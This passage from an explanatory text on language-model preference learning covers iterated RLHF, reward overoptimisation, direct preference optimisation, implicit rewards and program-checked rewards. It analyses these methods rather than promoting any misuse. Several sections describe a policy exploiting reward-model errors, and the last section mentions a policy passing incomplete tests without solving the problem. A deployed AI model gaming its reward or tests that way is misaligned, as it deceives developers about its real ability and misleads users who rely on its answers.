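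The same loop can hide the opposite error. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers are of a kind that is as good as the rest, but the reward model scores them 0.5 too low. With the same KL weight, their share falls below 0.1%. The next 1,000 comparisons then contain one or two of these answers instead of 200, so labellers have almost no chance to correct the score. The reward model will also seem to have improved, because the data now contain almost none of the answers it misjudges. Fresh labels therefore reduce how much the reward model overrates the current policy, but it may still underrate the best policy just as much.

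Old comparisons help if the developer keeps them, as do answers from outside the loop. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) alternates between optimising the policy against the current reward and updating the reward using both preferences and demonstrations. While the policy differs from the expert, the demonstrations push the reward towards the expert's behaviour and away from the policy's. Good behaviour that the policy has dropped therefore still influences the reward, provided the expert demonstrated it. However, AIRL also learns from the contrast between expert and policy, and its rewards failed the retraining test in PointMaze.

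### How often to relabel

If the policy trains for a long time between rounds of labelling, it can spend much of that time exploiting uncorrected errors in the reward model. If the rounds are very short, each one brings few labels, and the policy has to follow a reward that keeps changing. A reward model goes out of date as the policy moves, so the distance moved is a sensible trigger for relabelling. A developer could collect a new batch of labels whenever the KL divergence since the last batch, or the disagreement within an ensemble, passes some limit.

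*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of labelling and training. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for the labellers. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very small KL penalty.

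In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 units of KL divergence from its start. By the fourth round it stayed positive at such distances, even when the reward model was trained only on the latest batch of comparisons. That batch was no larger than the first, so the improvement must have come from which answers it compared. Training on the comparisons from all four rounds worked better still, but that set was four times as large. A batch-sized sample from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest batch, so the extra gain from pooling probably came mostly from having more data.

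Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's result didn't recover from early overoptimisation, and their mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues partly attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. A restart also makes every round a kind of retraining test, because the new policy learns from the latest reward alone.

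Ensembles of the reward models from successive rounds did no better than the newest model when the reward models were small, but almost as well as pooling the data when they were larger. For most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The experiment kept the schedule fixed, so it doesn't show how long the intervals should be. It also can't show whether the loop corrects mistakes that human labellers share, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

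### One problem with two levels

Alternation holds one stage fixed while it works on the other. A *bilevel*, or two-level, formulation includes the dependence between them in the problem itself. The outer level chooses the reward's parameters θ, and the inner level finds the best policy for that reward:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(w,l)\sim\pi^*_\theta}\big[-\log \hat P_\theta(w\succ l)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \pi^*_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \hat J_\theta(\pi)$$

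In *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024), the compared pairs come from the inner policy, so changing θ changes both the predicted choices and the pairs themselves. Ordinary alternation treats the pairs as fixed. Accounting for both effects requires a *hypergradient*, a derivative of the outer loss that includes how the inner problem's solution changes with θ. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) identifies the inner problem as the main technical difficulty because it is itself a reinforcement learning task.

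Even an exact solution wouldn't guarantee a good policy. The outer loss measures only how well the reward predicts choices, and some choices are easier to predict than others. Even a perfect reward model has a loss of 0.69 per comparison when two answers are equally good and labellers choose between them at random, but about 0.20 when labellers prefer one answer 95% of the time. A reward that leads the policy to mix excellent answers with poor ones can therefore have a lower loss than one that makes every answer excellent. Alternation creates no such incentive, because the refitting step can't influence which pairs it is fitted to.

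### Direct preference optimisation

With a KL penalty, the inner problem has the exponential solution described earlier:

$$\pi(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) for a language model is impractical, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that learning from comparisons doesn't require it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

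$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap that Bradley–Terry uses. Substituting the rest into the usual negative log-likelihood gives the loss for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO):

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_{(x,w,l)}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(l|x)}\right)$$

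where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Minimising this loss is ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or any sampling from the policy. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

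In DPO, as in the two-stage method, a β of 0.1 turns a 73% preference for one of two initially equally likely answers into odds of about 22,000 to 1. But DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, so there is no separate reward function that a developer could test or repair before the policy learns from it.

### Testing the reward inside the policy

The reward still exists. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of the form β log(π/π_start), which differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. A developer can easily compute this *implicit reward* for any answer from the probabilities that the trained and starting models give it. Its ranking accuracy can be measured like that of any other reward model, but only after training the policy.

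*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compared implicit rewards with ordinary, explicit reward models built from the same six language models and trained on the same data. The table gives average accuracies:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
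| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind as in training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The paper attributes the difference to how each kind of reward handles wording. An explicit reward model scores an internal representation of the whole answer, which largely captures its meaning. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and the tokens that could fill a given position share a fixed total probability, so making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer can make "Certainly" less likely, although both express agreement. In a controlled test, models were trained to prefer agreement to disagreement, using four wordings of each. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were always right, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

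*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also found, with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, that the implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit one. The mathematics and code result for models trained on chat is an exception that nobody has fully explained. Explicit reward models also had larger gaps between scores relative to the spread of those scores, which should make them better for training another policy. These results don't directly measure the quality of the DPO policy's answers, which could be good even if its implicit reward ranks other models' answers badly.

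### Why poor coverage still hurts

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives only the first two, so the comparisons never include the third. The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio between the first two probabilities has changed. So a policy could halve both probabilities and give the remaining half to the third answer without changing the loss. Even if the implicit reward must be accurate to within 0.01 on the first two answers, the third can still have nearly 10% of the probability when β is 0.1.

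In the two-stage method, the KL penalty applies to answers that the policy generates. An answer that the starting model never gives carries an infinite penalty, so the optimal policy never gives it unless its learned reward is also infinite. DPO comes from the same penalised objective but enforces the penalty only on answers in the dataset. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs *global coverage*, a limit on the frequency ratios of every possible policy. If the learned reward is bounded, the two-stage method needs a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model, though that limit can still be very large.

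They also tested a partial remedy called HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on unlabelled answers from the current policy. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred 50% of the HyPO summaries to the reference, compared with 44% for DPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. PPO still achieved a higher win rate in a similar set-up, but it requires training a reward model and a value network.

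The freedom that DPO leaves for answers outside the data can also help. During DPO training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers often fall, so other answers must gain. Song and colleagues show how this can improve the policy. Suppose three equally likely answers lie on a line in the model's feature space, with a mediocre answer between the best and the worst. Labellers compare only the mediocre answer with the worst. Training on that comparison shifts probability along the line towards the best answer, which might rise from 33% to 67% while the mediocre one drops to 24% and the worst to 9%. This works only if the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one also leads to better answers.

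### When do two stages beat one?

Under ideal conditions, training with or without a separate reward stage leads to the same policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* for cases where the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. With a KL penalty, the policy must also be able to represent the optimal solution. A reward model can't contain more information about what people prefer than the comparisons it was fitted to, and sampling from the policy adds no such information.

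Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine what happens when the models can't express everything they need to. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and judge policies by the true reward minus the KL penalty:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
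| **Policy can't** | Two stages are at least as good | Either can win |

When only the policy is limited, the two-stage method learns the exact reward and then finds the best available policy. DPO instead finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons, which may not be the one with the highest return. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy may not close this gap. When only the reward model is limited, the two-stage method passes the reward model's error to the policy, while DPO avoids that error. Reward models smaller than the policy used to be common. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

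Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion about limited reward models and add the effect of limited data. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and that a policy's log-probabilities depend in a similar way on d_P features. Leaving out constants, coverage factors and the cost of the KL penalty, the regret from n comparisons is of order

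$$\text{two stages: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

With 100 reward features, 100 policy features and β at 0.1, the expression for two-stage learning is 0.32 at 1,000 comparisons and 0.03 at 100,000, while DPO's is 1 and 0.01. They are equal at 10,000 comparisons. DPO's advantage with plentiful data is smaller than it appears, because with a fixed β the performance lost to the KL penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulate. If β falls at the best rate instead, DPO's expression becomes √(d_P/n). Which method does better then depends on whether the reward or the policy has fewer features, and Nika and colleagues argue that the reward can have far fewer in tasks with many steps.

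A reward can be simpler to learn than a policy. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where learning the reward only requires seeing that runs which reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others. Learning the policy directly requires comparisons that determine the best direction in every cell. Text is similar, because a policy's probability for the first word must reflect the value of everything that could follow it, while a reward model only has to score the finished answer.

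Shi and colleagues turn this into a statistical result for two-word answers in which only k of the first word's d features affect the reward. From n samples, an explicit reward model can have a squared error of order k log(d)/n, whereas DPO's is at least of order d/n. With d at 10,000 and k at 100, that is a factor of about 11, ignoring constants. But achieving the smaller error requires searching for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical. For a computationally efficient method, they prove only a rate of √(k log(d)/n), which is no better than DPO's lower bound at the sample sizes where that bound holds, roughly d² and above. The theorem therefore shows that a gap is possible in principle, but not that ordinary training achieves it.

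Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model from 2019, and treated a public model that detects harmful text as the true reward. Two-stage training did better when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers. An online version of DPO did better when they used the full policy but trained only the last layers of the reward model. When they limited both models, two-stage training did worse, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce. These results support the theory's predictions, though the experiments tested only one way of limiting each model.

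### A shortcut through simpler rewards

Swamy and colleagues found a gap between two-stage training and ordinary DPO even where their theorem predicts none. They trained policies and reward models on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries, starting from the same Pythia models. They used the DPO loss for both routes, so the optimiser could not explain the gap. For the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a new training pair. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policies to those trained by ordinary DPO. A further round of this procedure also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human labels.

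They tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, so the benefit didn't come just from having more training pairs. The further round still helped when all the original comparisons came from the starting policy, so the reward model didn't need more varied data. Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. If so, fitting a reward first restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

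This explanation predicts that the gap will disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, the advantage of two stages shrank to about one percentage point. It vanished when the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Both results fit the prediction, but they could have other causes. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. A reward model without access to the human-written summary can't score ROUGE-L well, and a poor reward model wouldn't help under any explanation.

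*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* disputes the related idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because a policy has to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. In its experiment, models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit one, yet the same model failed to write any correct routes. With β at 0.1, a policy can score correct answers one point higher than incorrect ones without making them more than 22,000 times as likely as they were under the starting model. If the starting model finds a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the trained one may still find it only once in 45 million.

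The two papers partly agree. The paper on implicit rewards accepts that the difference between judging and writing may affect how good the trained policies are, and denies only that it explains the lower accuracy of implicit rewards. Swamy and colleagues' results come from one summarising task, where the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of data. They expect the gap to disappear with unlimited data, but no experiment has come close to testing that.

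### Rewards from checked answers

A program that checks answers removes the first stage, since there is no reward function to fit and no labels to collect. But the policy still trains to score well on a function that can differ from what people want, and the regret still splits into overrating, underrating and a shortfall. One advantage is that a check for equality with a known solution works the same way however unusual the answer is, whereas a reward model can become unreliable far from its training data.

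Incomplete tests overrate some flawed programs. A program with a bug that affects 5% of inputs passes two random tests 90% of the time and 34 tests 17% of the time. Suppose a model writes correct programs 20% of the time, programs with such a bug 30% of the time and useless programs the other 50%. All passing programs earn the same reward, so the best policy under a weak KL penalty writes them in their original proportions and rarely writes programs that fail. With two tests, 42% of its programs are correct, and with 34 tests 79% are. Stronger optimisation can't improve on this, because a flawed program that passes earns as much as a correct one. Actual training can also do worse if the policy finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

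Parsing errors can make a checker reject correct answers. A checker written to match "1/2" may reject "0.5", or miss a correct result outside the required box. The policy can usually learn the accepted format, so the lasting harm may be small, but the training curve becomes misleading. A model that solves 60% of problems and formats half of its answers correctly scores 30%, and training could double that score without the model solving any more problems. Reading a sample of rejected answers before training would reveal these errors, and reading accepted ones may reveal gaps in the tests. For tasks with several requirements, designers must also decide whether to give partial credit, which affects how fast and how much the policy learns.

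Published accounts of training suggest that developers have kept the second stage, whether the reward comes from a learned model or from a program that checks the output. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that the most capable language models almost always came from two-stage training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learned by reinforcement learning on their own outputs, not by fitting a fixed dataset. Programmed checks haven't replaced learned rewards, though, because no program can verify qualities such as clarity and tact.
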